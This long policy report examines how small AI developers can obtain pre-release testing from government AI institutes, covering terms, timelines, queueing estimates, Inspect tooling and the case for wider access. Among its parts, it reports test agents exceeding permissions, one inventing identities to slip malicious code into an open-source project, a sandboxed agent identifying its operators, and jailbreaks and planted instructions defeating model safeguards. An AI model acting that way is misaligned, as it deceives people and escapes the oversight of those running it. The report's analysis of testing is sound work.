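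A classified test would probably require the lab to send a working copy of the model to a government machine, because secret test questions could hardly be sent to a university server. The lab's staff are unlikely to hold security clearances, so they might get only a general warning, without the details needed to fix a problem. In 2024, the AI Security Institute was still working out how to tell developers about findings related to national security.

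British testers, as well as evaluators from other US agencies, might see the lab's model or its results, since the 2024 agreements envisaged close work between the US and UK institutes. Relations between the two governments can interfere with this. The Trump administration asked American developers not to share new models with the UK institute before release, then dropped the request in October 2026, according to a Telegraph report covered in The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. An American startup that sought a British test that summer could have gone against its own government's wishes.

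### How long the test takes

The only published estimates of testing time are from the AI Security Institute's 2024 description of its three levels of testing, which it called an ideal still in progress:

- Light, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report.
- Standard tests, with some manual work and expert attacks, take one to two weeks.
- Elevated tests, with full expert attacks and sometimes studies of human uplift, can take several weeks.

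The lab has four weeks if it wants to keep two for repairs. A light test followed by a standard one could use up all four, leaving no time to sign an agreement or transfer files. An elevated test would almost certainly not fit. Because worrying results lead to more intensive tests, the release date is most likely to slip if the lab's model is dangerous. A lab that cannot delay its release should decide in advance what it will do if the first results are bad and the second round has not finished.

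No published term requires a developer to leave its model unchanged during testing, and OpenAI's test depended on changing the safeguards between rounds. But capability results apply to the version tested, and further training can make them out of date. The institute was considering doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, earlier versions that closely resemble the final one, though it did not know how to define "close enough". Proxy testing would suit the lab quite well. The lab could offer a nearly finished model a month before the six weeks begin and keep later changes small. If it then retrained the model to remove hazardous knowledge, it would need at least a short second test.

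### Fees, liability and security standards

The UK institute probably does not charge for tests, given that the Google DeepMind memorandum creates no financial commitments. But nobody has published a statement that testing is free or that the institute will pay a small developer's computing bills.

The lack of any public liability clause is more worrying, because a test can go wrong. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes British cyber tests in which AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of those actions. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developer's cyber safeguards. A human rejected the code, and investigators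 found no real-world harm.

If the code had gone in and damaged someone's systems, it is unclear whether the institute, the developer or neither would have had to pay. A volunteer group might not survive a lawsuit that Anthropic could, so a small developer should ask for written confirmation that the institute takes responsibility for how it runs a test. It should also ask whether the test environment connects to the internet. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations after the episode.

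Published security requirements cover only the testers, and only in outline. The AI Security Institute said it had built its systems with government security experts, and that it regularly hired or assigned people to try to break in and limited access by role. It set no security standard for developers, but it could still refuse to work with a lab whose security was poor, because test questions and results about weapons would be sensitive wherever they were stored.

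### What changes for open weights

Neither institute appears to have published special terms for developers who plan to release their weights, but the practical differences are large, and some favour the small developer. If the lab sends over its weights, the institute can run the model on its own machines and fine-tune it without the lab's help. The lab then doesn't have to provide a test server, special accounts or a guarantee about logging.

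The monitoring and bans that protected OpenAI's system don't work on people who download a model, so the institute would have to test versions that users could create by modifying it. The institute's 2024 account listed several ways to bring out hidden abilities, including fine-tuning on questions from a particular field and connecting the model to software tools. For the lab's biology model, testers might train away the refusals, then train it further on scientific papers, and measure what it could do after each step. This is more work than sending questions to a finished product, and no test can cover every modification users will think of. The lab and the institute would have to agree on how much effort and computing power to expect from a realistic attacker.

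If the weights leaked during testing, the model would in effect be released, and the lab could no longer delay publication or fix the model first. The lab could reduce this risk by keeping the weights on its own server and giving testers remote access, but it would then need the engineer and the logging guarantee after all. The institute might also refuse to send its most sensitive questions to that server.

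The reduced-safeguard version adds little risk here, because skilled users could soon make their own. Two other versions need more care. A lab that filtered dangerous biology out of its training data may also have an unfiltered model for comparison, which could be much more dangerous than anything it plans to publish. The testers may create the other by fine-tuning the model to see how harmful it can become. The AI Security Institute acknowledged that evaluators might produce systems riskier than the originals, which would need protection to match that risk. Before sending any weights, the lab should agree in writing with the institute on who may copy them, who controls the modified versions, and when the institute will delete both.

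## How many models can the institutes test, and who waits?

A small developer that accepts every term still needs an institute with time to test its model. Published totals suggest that CAISI completes about 24 evaluations a year and that UK AISI tests about 15 models. Neither has published a queue or a rule for who goes first. If large companies go first, a simple calculation gives everyone else an average wait of seven and a half months, but that figure depends heavily on its assumptions.

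### Budgets and staff

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has far more money than CAISI. Its website lists funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. The institute also has priority access to over £1.5 billion of computing equipment in two national programmes, though it presumably shares those machines with other users. The web page is undated, but its figures probably date from between December 2025 and September 2026, because the page links to a report from December 2025 and names an interim director, and Henry de Zoete was director by September 2026.

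Other funding totals for the institute cover longer or unstated periods. The June 2025 Spending Review gave it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, enough for about three and a half years at £66 million a year. A May 2026 New York Times article, republished in The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, put its government backing at £360 million, presumably over several years, and its workforce at roughly 100. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million for testing new systems and developing technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is nearly two years of the current budget, but the Treasury did not say what period the money covers.

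FedScoop reported that CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. That figure may be a maximum, because the January spending deal allowed "up to" $10 million for the center, out of $55 million for AI research at NIST, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B 'Minibus' Funding Deal*. The Associated Press, in a story that Peru's El Comercio ran in Spanish, put CAISI's funding at about an eighth of its British counterpart's and mentioned staff departures.

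The bill to write CAISI into law would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will need closer to $100 million. He proposed that amount in committee but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know the right figure. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte that people who can test models can easily earn more in the private sector, and that he wanted CAISI to recruit them for "tours of duty". Short postings might attract better people, but the center would have to keep training replacements.

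| | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | £66 million, on an AI Security Institute page probably written between December 2025 and September 2026 | $10 million for fiscal 2026, reported by FedScoop in July 2026 | No figure found |
| Other funding | £240 million in June 2025, £120 million in October 2026 | $20 million a year proposed in a bill, July 2026 | €9.08 million tender for outside technical help, 2025 |
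| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, same page as the budget | No figure found | 36 people in the unit responsible, July 2026, roles not given |
| Compute | Priority access to over £1.5 billion of equipment, same page | No figure found | No figure found |
| Completed tests | Over 30 models, November 2023 to October 2025 | More than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026 | None reported by early December 2026 |

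### How many tests a year?

NIST did not say when it began counting CAISI's 40 evaluations. If the count began with the first testing agreements in late August 2024, it covers just over 20 months, or about two evaluations a month. An earlier start would mean a lower rate. The total also includes tests from both before and after release, in unknown proportions.

Hersey reported that the UK institute tested 16 models in its first year. AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in a written answer on 28 October 2025 that the institute had tested over 30 since November 2023 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), so it tested about 14, or somewhat more, in its second year. The institute had about two dozen researchers in February 2024 and later had more than 100 technical staff. Its technical workforce therefore grew about fourfold, while the number of models it tested each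 year seems to have stayed much the same.

One likely reason is that each test became harder. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, and says that the models with the strongest safeguards required longer and more sophisticated attacks. Many of the new staff may also have gone into research, and the leading companies release a limited number of models that the institute wants to test.

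The budgets support the same conclusion. CAISI's $10 million divided by 24 evaluations is about $420,000 per evaluation. UK AISI's £66 million divided by 15 models is £4.4 million per model, or nearly $6 million. The two figures can't be compared directly, because CAISI counts evaluations, UK AISI counts models, and the British budget also pays for a large research programme and grants. But they do mean that a small developer shouldn't expect the extra £120 million to produce a matching increase in the number of models tested.

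UK AISI appears to have few testers to spare. Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, a Russian summary of a September 2026 Financial Times report, says several of the institute's staff were on sick leave because of stress. The reported causes included a tight schedule for testing unreleased models and fears about the technology.

### How many requests a year?

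No institute has published the number of requests it receives, so any estimate of demand depends on what counts as a request. Here, a request means a developer asking one institute to test one separately named or numbered model before release. Early snapshots, smaller variants and repeat tests of the same model don't count as separate requests.

Five large companies have announced agreements with CAISI. Anthropic and OpenAI each had at least three models in 2026 that would count as requests (Mythos, Fable and Mythos 5.1 from Anthropic; GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI). If all five companies submitted three models a year, they would make 15 requests, and at two to four each they would make 10 to 20. The UK institute tests about 15 models a year, in the middle of that range, but its total includes tests after release.

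Small open-weight developers are much harder to count. Mistral AI, Cohere, Stability AI, EleutherAI and Ai2 would make five requests a year if each submitted its main model, or four if one saw no need. That count leaves out every university lab. If 20 academic groups a year asked for tests of biology or cyber models, small developers would make more requests than the five large companies combined. If everyone who posts a fine-tuned model online asked for a test, no institute could keep up. Four requests a year is therefore close to the lowest plausible figure, because it assumes that hardly anyone outside the best-known groups asks.

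The White House framework reportedly excludes open-weight models, so it is unlikely to relieve CAISI of any of these requests. The testers also have other work. The January spending deal directed NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities and foreign models, as MeriTalk reported, so CAISI can't drop its assessments of Chinese models to make room for an American startup. In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to AI companies that want independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published on 1 December 2026. The institute must also publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. The offer to companies has no stated minimum size, so a startup could reasonably cite it in a letter. But the announcement names only the heads of Anthropic, Google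 DeepMind and OpenAI as people the prime minister had spoken to or planned to speak to.

### Who goes first?

None of the three bodies has published a waiting list or an order of priority. The UK institute's 2024 criteria cover which models are worth testing but don't set an order for testing them. In his September letter to a parliamentary committee, de Zoete wrote that the institute's relationships let it test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. That suggests the most capable new models get the institute's attention, though he wasn't describing the order of testing. The unpublished White House framework may set an order for testing closed models.

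The only testing order to become public concerned which government would test first. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to a Reuters summary that CNA published as *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

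Mint reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official told Politico that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

The effect of the request is hard to judge. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, but Mint and Business Standard mention only Mythos 5.1. De Zoete's letter about that model predates Politico's report, and Anthropic had restricted the model to US organisations, which is different from making Britain wait its turn. OpenAI gave the institute GPT-6 Astra before release, but if the US-first policy already applied to every frontier model, as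 the official claimed, British testers may have received Astra after American ones.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan announced the next day that Britain would keep its pre-release access. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together, and said he was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest generation of models, NDTV Profit reported.

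When governments test a model in sequence, the second tester gets only the time the first one leaves. If a company plans to release a model in six weeks and the US review takes 30 days, British testers have 12 days, enough for a light test but not for a study of whether the model helps novices. The September request reportedly went to OpenAI and Anthropic, and no report mentions smaller companies. A small American developer would face the same problem if a similar request ever applied to it.

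### A worked example of a queue

There is no published waiting time, but a simple queueing model, known as M/M/1, can show how waits might build up. It assumes one team that tests one AI model at a time. Requests arrive at random, so some months bring several and others none. Test lengths also vary at random, with many short tests, a few long ones, and an average of half a month.

Two numbers determine the wait. One is λ (lambda), the number of requests a year, and the other is μ (mu), the number of tests the team can complete in a year if it always has work. Their ratio, ρ (rho) = λ/μ, is the share of the time that the team is busy. If the team takes requests in the order they arrive, then:

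average wait before a test starts, in years = ρ / (μ − λ)

At CAISI's rate of 24 tests a year, a team that receives 20 requests a year is busy five-sixths of the time. The average wait is 0.833 / (24 − 20) = 0.208 years, or 2.5 months. The test then takes another half month on average.

A queue forms even though the team can handle more requests than it gets. When no request arrives for three weeks, the team can't save that time for when four arrive at once. The less slack the team has, the longer it takes to clear each backlog, so waits rise steeply as demand approaches 24.

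| Requests a year | Average wait before a test starts |
|---|---|
| 12 | 0.5 months |
| 16 | 1 month |
| 20 | 2.5 months |
| 22 | 5.5 months |
| 23 | 11.5 months |
| 24 or more | No stable average, because the queue keeps growing |

Now suppose that 16 of the 20 requests come from large companies and four from small developers. The team always takes a waiting large company first, but doesn't interrupt a test that has already started. Let ρ_L be the share of the team's time that large companies use, and let R be the average time a new arrival waits for the test in progress to finish, counting zero if the team is free.

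R = λ / μ²

average wait for large companies = R / (1 − ρ_L)

average wait for small developers = R / ((1 − ρ_L) × (1 − ρ))

Here R is 20 / 576 = 0.035 years, or about 0.42 months, and ρ_L is 16 / 24, or two-thirds. On average, large companies wait 1.25 months and small developers wait 7.5 months. The average over all 20 requests is still 2.5 months, so putting large companies first only shifts waiting time from them to small developers.

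Any extra demand also lengthens small developers' wait the most. If small developers made seven requests a year instead of four, their wait would rise to nearly three years, while the large companies' wait would rise only from 1.25 to 1.4 months. If the three extra requests came instead from another large company, such as Meta after signing an agreement, small developers would wait more than four and a half years.

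If small developers made 20 requests a year on top of the 16 from large companies, the team could not test every model. Large companies would still wait only a month and a half, but the team would have time for just eight small developers a year, so the backlog would grow by 12 each year. In practice, most of the developers left waiting would give up and publish without a test.

The university lab with six weeks until release needs its report by the end of week four. If the team received 20 requests a year and took them in order, the chance of getting the report in time would be 1 − e^(−(μ − λ)t), or about 26%, where t is four weeks in years. If large companies went first, the lab would have a one-in-six chance of finding the team free on the day it asked. Otherwise it would wait for the current test to finish, then for any large companies already in line and any that joined before its turn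 came.

### How much the answer depends on the assumptions

The rate of 24 a year is the number of evaluations CAISI seems to have completed, and its capacity may have been higher. If the center received only about 40 requests in that period, it may have had testers to spare. If it could complete 36 a year, then with the same 20 requests, large companies would wait about ten days and small developers about three weeks, compared with 7.5 months at the lower rate. The center's capacity may also have fallen since May because of staff departures. Nobody outside CAISI can tell which is closer to the truth, so the 7.5 months is not a forecast.

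Real institutes also test several models at once. Four teams that each needed two months per test would also complete 24 a year. With 20 requests taken in order, the average wait would fall from about two and a half months to two, but each test would take four times as long, so the developer would get its report after about four months instead of three. For a lab with a fixed release date, the length of the test can matter as much as the wait.

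Tests vary widely in length. The British institute's team took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in spring 2026, according to The Indian Express, and the institute published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. In 2025, OpenAI and the institute worked on safeguards for about three months before GPT-5 came out. The methods in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* range from automatically graded questions to controlled trials with human participants, so two tests counted in the same yearly total may involve very different work.

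Variation in test length affects the wait even when the average stays the same, because one very long test holds up everyone behind it. For a single team, each wait in the example is multiplied by (1 + c²) / 2, where c is the standard deviation of test lengths divided by their average. The example assumes c is 1. If every test took exactly two weeks, c would be 0 and the small developers' wait would halve to under four months. If c were 2, with many quick tests and an occasional very long one, they would wait nearly 19 months.

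Requests don't arrive at random either. A company that talks to testers every week can tell them months ahead when its next model is due, so they can reserve time for it, which probably shortens its wait further. But rivals often release models close together, which makes busy periods worse for everyone.

Putting large companies first in the example is also an assumption. It is plausible given existing agreements and the attention that the largest models receive, but no institute has said that it does this. An institute that ranked requests by danger could test a university's unusually capable biology model before a routine update from OpenAI.

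## What do the institutes offer without a testing agreement?

A developer that can't get a government test, or can't wait for one, can download the UK institute's testing software and run more than 200 public evaluations on an unreleased model without permission. NIST also has a testbed that anyone may apply to use, but its first tasks don't cover weapons or hacking. The institutes' research, grants and reports on other developers' models are mostly useful to a lab planning its next release.

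### How Inspect runs an evaluation

The UK institute built its software, Inspect, for its own work and made it free in May 2024. According to UK AISI's *Inspect*, the software's documentation, an evaluation has three parts. A dataset holds the questions, usually with a correct answer or grading notes. A solver sends each question to the model and collects the reply. A scorer compares the reply with the correct answer by matching text or having a language model grade it.

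One example in Inspect's documentation tests whether a model can keep track of what people believe. Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to a pantry, and the model must work out where she will look for it. Inspect prompts the model to reason step by step and then to criticise its own answer. It then uses a model to grade the result against the correct answer, "pantry". Inspect logs every exchange, so the developer can check whether an answer was marked wrong because of the model's mistake or the grader's. A test of dangerous knowledge can work the same way with different questions.

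Inspect works with models running on the developer's own computers as well as with commercial services, so the university lab could test its model without sending the weights to anyone. But if the lab used a company's hosted model to grade the answers, that company would receive them. For hazardous biology, the lab should use a local grader or only multiple-choice questions, which don't need a grader model.

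In August 2025 the AI Security Institute released a toolkit for building sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a model can reach. Tests that let the model run code or use other tools need one. Sandboxes can fail even when experts build them. According to an April 2026 post listed in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, an agent in one of the institute's sandboxes identified the organisation by name and inferred who was operating it, despite the staff's initial countermeasures. Agents acted against real targets in the British cyber tests, so a small lab has good reason to cut off internet access altogether.

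The Inspect software is good enough for professional testers. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deceptive behaviour, dropped its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. The playbook, released in June 2026, explains how the institute isolates tests, controls costs and runs the largest open-weight models. The institute wrote it for anyone from a single researcher to an organisation starting from scratch.

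### Public tests and secret ones

Developers using Inspect don't have to write their own questions, because a companion collection, Inspect Evals, contains ready-made tests from many researchers. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* explains that setting up a test of an AI agent used to take a lot of time, but a developer can now run several well-known ones with a single command. The package page for *inspect-evals 0.30.0* recommends 35 GB of free disk space, a modest amount.

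The middle column below draws on UK AISI's *Inspect Evals* catalogue. The right-hand column is an assessment of what would remain unknown after a test.

| What the lab wants to know | Public tests available | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model know hazardous science? | 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security | Whether a novice could use that knowledge |
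| Can it break into computer systems? | 40 professional-level competition challenges, and a separate set of 40 real flaws in web applications | Whether it could get through a defended network |
| Do its refusals hold? | Standard jailbreaks, and 500 expert-written prompts about national security and public safety | Whether they would survive further training |
| Would it try to evade oversight? | Tests of reasoning about oversight and getting around it | Whether it behaves differently outside a test |

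The AI Security Institute keeps some of its best tests private, including Chemistry QA and Biology QA, two sets of questions it developed to measure scientific ability. They cover experiment design and laboratory technique as well as general knowledge. The institute has published experts' average scores, 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology, but an outside lab can't find out how its own model compares.

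Keeping test questions secret keeps them out of models' training data and away from attackers, who might find some of them useful. Public questions may already be in a model's training data. A small developer that trained its model from scratch can search the data for them, but one that fine-tuned someone else's model usually can't, because few companies publish their training data.

Volunteers contribute many of the public tests, so a lab should read a sample of the questions and answers before trusting a score. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025), a paper about Inspect Evals, leaves some of the difficulties of running such a collection unresolved.

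Testing on a small budget can make a model look safer than it is. UK AISI has reported that AI agents solve more cyber tasks when testers let them use more computing power, and that tests with the usual caps miss some of their abilities. If a lab stops each attempt after ten minutes to save money, it may conclude that its model can't hack, even though the model would have succeeded within an hour. One of the institute's free tools, optstop, helps by ending tests whose results are already precise and continuing those that are still uncertain.

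The lab would probably learn most by running the same tests on the reduced-safeguard version of its model and on the strongest models that people can already download. If the downloadable models do as well or better on every hazardous subject, publication probably adds little danger in those subjects. If the lab's model is far ahead in biology, that result is specific evidence that could persuade an institute to select it for full testing. The multiple-choice tests should take days at most, so the lab could run them in the first of its six weeks.

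### The NIST testbed

The AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which NIST launched in July 2026, scores models on data that their developers have never seen. NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs it, not CAISI. Its rules are much clearer than those for a national-security test. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) opens participation to anyone who accepts the rules and the participation agreement, and gives an email address for requests. According to the road map, NIST tests models "on a first come, first served basis, as capacity allows", so on paper a university that applied a day before OpenAI would be tested first.

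Capacity may be very small, however. NIST plans four phases and will accept only "a very limited number" of outside models in the first. It has set no dates for the later phases and no maximum wait. Testing was due to begin in August 2026. Mid-month, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed scores for only one model, which NIST had included as an example.

NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the three opening tasks, all of which combine images with text:

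- In the quantum task, the model classifies images of measurements from quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons. There are 641 trials.
- In the genomics task, it checks whether software has correctly identified variations in human DNA. There are 10,000 trials.
- In the public safety task, it looks at three frames from a video and decides whether they show an emergency. There are 3,000 trials.

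The scoring is designed for practical use. In the public safety task, a false alarm wastes a dispatcher's time and a missed event leaves people without help. NIST's *Public Safety Visual Event Recognition* (2026) gives a false alarm 20 times the cost of a miss and assumes that real events make up 1% of cases. Cases without an event are therefore 99 times as common, and 20 × 99 gives the weight in the final formula:

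score = share of events missed + 1,980 × share of false alarms

A perfect model scores 0, and one that always answers "no event" scores 1. The example model scored about 0.07. If NIST applied the published weights, the model raised no false alarms and missed about 7% of the events, because with only 3,000 trials, a single false alarm would have added at least 0.66 to its score.

This result could be useful to a startup selling software to emergency services, but the test doesn't measure whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. The university lab's language model can't enter the current tests unless it accepts images. NIST intends to add language tasks and eventually hundreds of tests, but it has not announced one for dangerous capabilities.

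The testbed's public pages don't require a model to be on the market already. NIST's *FAQs* allow any model that works with the testbed's interface and meets the evaluation criteria. NIST also promises to protect submitted models as controlled unclassified information, a federal category for sensitive material that isn't secret. An unreleased model therefore seems eligible, though the participation agreement may contain further conditions. NIST publishes the scores with the names of the model and the submitting organisation, so a developer that wants a confidential assessment before launch would be better off running Inspect itself.

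An academic lab could also take part by supplying a test. NIST invites researchers to submit a private dataset and a task, and then measures how well leading models perform on them. A biology department with unpublished data could learn how well the best models handle its subject without releasing the data. NIST will choose the early datasets based on how easy they are to add and how much difference they are likely to make.

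The US Department of Energy has a more specialised testbed called Mjölnir. According to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*, energy companies, their suppliers, national laboratories and research organisations can upload models and attack them to see how easily someone could manipulate them or extract private information. A small developer of software for power grids might find it more useful than AITE. The article doesn't mention tests for weapons knowledge or whether a model must be public.

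### Research with the institutes

The UK institute is not publicly known to have tested any EleutherAI model before release, but its researchers have worked closely with EleutherAI. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from EleutherAI, the institute and elsewhere studied whether removing dangerous material from the training data would make an open-weight model harder to misuse.

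The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on filtered data. The filter first searched for suspicious keywords, then used a classifier to decide which of the flagged documents to remove. The team then attacked the filtered models by training them on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much of this training as models protected by earlier methods. The team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

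The filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them, for example through a search tool. The study also used questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, so it did not measure whether a novice could do more harm with one model than another.

In the institute's October 2026 study of protein models, by contrast, further training could undo the filtering. The two results don't contradict each other, because protein models and language models learn from very different data. A lab building a protein model therefore can't assume that the 300-million-token result applies to its model.

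*Deep Ignorance* was useful to open-weight developers in general, but it was not a pre-release test. The researchers chose the models to answer a scientific question and could take as long as the experiments needed.

The university lab can apply the method without joining a project, but it must filter the data before training begins. With six weeks left, the lab would have to retrain its model from scratch. If that is too expensive, the study will help only with the lab's next model.

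### Grants

The UK institute has funded outside researchers on a much larger scale than it is publicly known to have tested small developers' models. In October 2024 it invited applications from academia, industry and civil society for grants of up to £200,000 on systemic safety, which covers how society copes with AI as well as how individual models behave. It announced 20 recipients in April 2025. The institute's separate Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. Its first round supported 60 projects, and by February 2026 the institute and its partners had contributed £27 million, according to UK AISI.

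A £200,000 grant might pay a researcher at an academic lab for two or three years, or cover the computing for many rounds of safety tests. It could also fund work on testing the lab's own models, if the lab proposed it as research that others could use. But the institute took nearly six months from its first call to announce the awards, so a grant would come too late for a release six weeks away. The announcements also don't promise recipients a government test.

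The titles of the institute's blog posts from February to late October 2026 include no new call for grants. The institute may advertise calls elsewhere, so an interested lab may want to check the funding pages too.

### Reports on models that are already public

In *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), CAISI compared three of the Chinese company's models with American ones. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American agents to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. The same model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, while the American models complied with 8%.

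Hansen's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* reported that in February 2026 CAISI was looking for companies that could quickly set up newly released open-weight models and run them at scale without keeping the testers' data. NIST hoped to award a contract in the third quarter of the fiscal year. A contract might let CAISI test more open models, but the notice concerned models that developers had already published.

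In July 2026 CAISI and the UK institute jointly found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks. The UK institute also found that month that GLM-5.2 was only months behind closed models. A small developer can compare its own model with GLM-5.2. If the university lab's model does much worse on the same public cyber tests, publishing it is unlikely to give hackers much that they don't already have.

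Developers can also use the reports to decide what to fix in later releases. After reading the DeepSeek results, a startup might test its own agent against planted instructions before launch, and DeepSeek could train its next model to resist them better. But the findings come too late to affect the decision to publish the tested model's weights.

A report after release still has some value for that model's users. A hospital could decide not to connect the model to patient records, and a company that hosts the model could add filters.

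### Singapore, Japan, Korea and Canada

Singapore has the most relevant scheme for a small company. In July 2025, its media and technology regulator and the AI Verify Foundation opened the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, where companies that use generative AI can apply to be paired with specialist testers. Like the EU's regulatory sandboxes, it is for applications, such as a customer-service chatbot. Singapore also offers Project Moonshot, a free toolkit that developers can use to test language models themselves.

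The other three countries' institutes are mostly known for different work. Japan's has published guides to safety evaluation and simulated attacks. Korea's is part of a government-funded research institute, and Canada's supports outside researchers through the research organisation CIFAR, which could suit an academic lab looking for funding. It is unclear whether any of the three would test an unreleased model for a small developer on request. A lab in one of these countries has reason to write to its national institute, since a smaller institute with fewer large companies to serve might have more time to help.

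Governments also test models together. In July 2025 an international exercise examined AI agents for fraud, cyber threats and leaks of sensitive information. A year later, the countries' measurement network met in Seoul to work on best practice. The summaries from UK AISI describe shared methods and contain no invitation for developers to enter their models. A small developer can use what these groups publish, but it would still need to persuade one of the institutes to test its own model.

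## Should access be widened, and how?

Access should be widened, but mainly for the few small developers whose models do unusually well on dangerous tasks. Most small developers' models are less capable than models anyone can already download, and testing them all would take testers away from the most capable systems. A short automated screen could find the exceptions. But if the screen missed one and the developer published the weights, nobody could recall them.

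### The case for testing more developers

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) warns that publishing the weights of a dangerous model creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The model's refusals may offer little protection. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the institute's hacking tasks, but testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. The paper is about leading open models, but its reasoning applies to any downloadable model with dangerous capabilities, whoever trained it.

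Supporters of open weights accept part of this. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter from 25 organisations including Meta, Microsoft and Mistral, concedes that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that openness also makes models safer, because many people can look for flaws and defenders get tools as good as the attackers'. This is convincing for flaws that someone can patch, but much less so for dangerous knowledge, because a researcher who discovers that a model helps with pathogens can't delete it from other people's computers. The letter also asks for shared evaluation frameworks and no premature restrictions, both of which are compatible with voluntary testing before release.

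Small developers also lack the information needed for a serious test. The AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that detailed work on how AI could cause harm often needs highly sensitive information about particular methods and the people who might use them. Outsiders can still do some testing without it. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a set of offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. But refusals are fairly easy to check, and government knowledge is more useful for measuring uplift.

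The third argument is about competition. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories warned that a review framework known only to the largest companies could entrench them. Buyers may be one reason, since a bank could reasonably prefer a model that government testers have examined, even without seeing their findings. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that the exclusion of open models from the US framework had started to matter to banks, payment firms and merchants choosing AI suppliers.

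Developers outside the testing system avoid the staff time that testing takes and the launch delays it can cause. It is unclear how many buyers check whether a model has had a government test. PYMNTS, relaying a WIRED story, reported in August that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities. That could help Meta or Nvidia, but probably not a small university lab.

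### The case against

The usual objection to widening access is that testers are scarce and should work on the most capable models. The UK institute mostly did this in its first year, and SaferAI's Chloé Touzet wanted European regulators to do the same. The capability gap between models can be large. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. On another test, those American models gained the ability to run their own code on the target in an average of 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

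But the testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. An attacker might therefore get more help from the weaker model. Large companies also have their own testing staff and can act on a fault after launch, so a government tester may prevent more harm at a small lab that has neither. The argument for putting capability first is still good, but it is strongest when capability means ability in a dangerous field.

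A second objection is that most small models add little to what is already public. UK AISI's choice of models for its July comparison fits this view. It picked GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was a candidate to lead open-weight models in cyber capability when it came out. An attacker has little reason to want a model that is well behind the best downloadable one in every dangerous subject. There is now a fair amount of evidence on whether small developers' models are that far behind.

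The last objection is that people may mistake a test for approval, although the AI Security Institute does not treat its tests as certification. A startup could still write "tested by the UK government" on its download page, and many users would take that as a pass. Large companies already create this risk by publishing their own accounts of government tests. An institute could reduce the risk by making developers agree to limits on what they may say, or by publishing a short statement of which abilities it did and did not test.

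Advocates of more testing can add to the confusion. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) compares AI evaluation with car crash tests and the approval of aircraft and drugs. Those comparisons make a good case for independent evaluation, but regulators in some of those fields do decide whether a product is safe enough to sell.

### How far behind are open models?

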